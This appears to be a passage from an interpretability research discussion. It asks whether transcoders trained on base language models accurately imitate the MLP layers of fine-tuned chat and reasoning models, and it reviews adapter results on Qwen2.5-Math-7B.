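There is little direct evidence on whether transcoders trained on base models work in chat models. Lieberum and colleagues tested only SAEs in chat models and on subsets of The Pile. McDougall and colleagues don't compare the base and chat versions of their transcoders. Their one transcoder result for a chat model uses a single prompt and compares how many latents different designs need to account for the output, which doesn't measure how accurately they imitate the MLPs.

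Other researchers have avoided the question by training transcoders on the model they want to study. Ameisen and colleagues trained Haiku's transcoders on a mix of pretraining and fine-tuning data. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained transcoders directly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 10 billion tokens of web text for four epochs. This avoids the problem of fine-tuning changing the layer, but the layer's inputs can still shift when the model writes out its reasoning. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) trained transcoders on a version of Pythia-410M fine-tuned to predict cell types, and tested them on a held-out 10% of the data. Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders raised the loss somewhat, but removing the MLPs raised it much more.

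*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest measurement. They studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version of it fine-tuned on reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1. As a baseline, they restored the original weights in all of the reasoning model's MLPs. Perfect base-trained transcoders at every layer, with $\mathbf{v}$ equal to zero, would produce exactly the same hybrid.

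On 5 million tokens written by the reasoning model, the hybrid disagreed with that model about the most likely next token 28.5% of the time. The original Qwen model disagreed with it 39.2% of the time. The hybrid also showed little sign of reasoning on benchmarks. Transcoders trained on the base model would probably do worse than the hybrid, because they would add their own errors. The 28.5% figure may not apply to ordinary chat models, since this fine-tuning used 800,000 examples and was meant to change how the model solves problems. It also comes from replacing all 28 MLPs, and reverting only one layer would presumably do much less damage.

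Hu and colleagues then trained small transcoders, which they call adapters, to supply the missing change:

$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) + T(\mathbf{x}) \approx \text{MLP}'(\mathbf{x}).$$

Adapters with an average of 0.1 active latents per layer, or about three per token across the whole model, cut the disagreement from 28.5% to 13.6%. With 10 per layer, it fell to 9.2%, close to the 8.5% from fine-tuning the MLPs themselves on the same data. In this pair of models, the layers changed enough to matter, but a few latents could capture most of the change. Adding an adapter to a base-trained transcoder might be a way to update it with little compute, although this would not correct the transcoder's existing errors.

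Some of the adapter latents promote words like "wait", which reasoning models write when they reconsider an answer. In the example that Hu and colleagues traced, these latents depended mostly on representations already in the base model and on few other adapter latents. This is the difficult case for a transcoder trained on the base model, because familiar inputs now lead to a new output.

Hu and colleagues trained the adapters inside the modified model, so the training inputs already included errors from earlier layers. Replacing only some of the layers changed the predictions less than replacing all of them, which suggests that the errors weren't building up unnoticed. One term in the training loss penalized inaccurate output when activations passed from one model's layers to the other's. Without this term, the error in the internal states remained low, but replacing some of the layers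 changed the predictions substantially more.

The adapters were less reliable outside their training setting. To suppress the "wait" latents in the reasoning model itself, Hu and colleagues added an adapter with those latents' effects reversed. At full strength, the adapter made the model's output incoherent, so they used half strength. They suspect that the encoder's inputs in the reasoning model differed too much from those in training.
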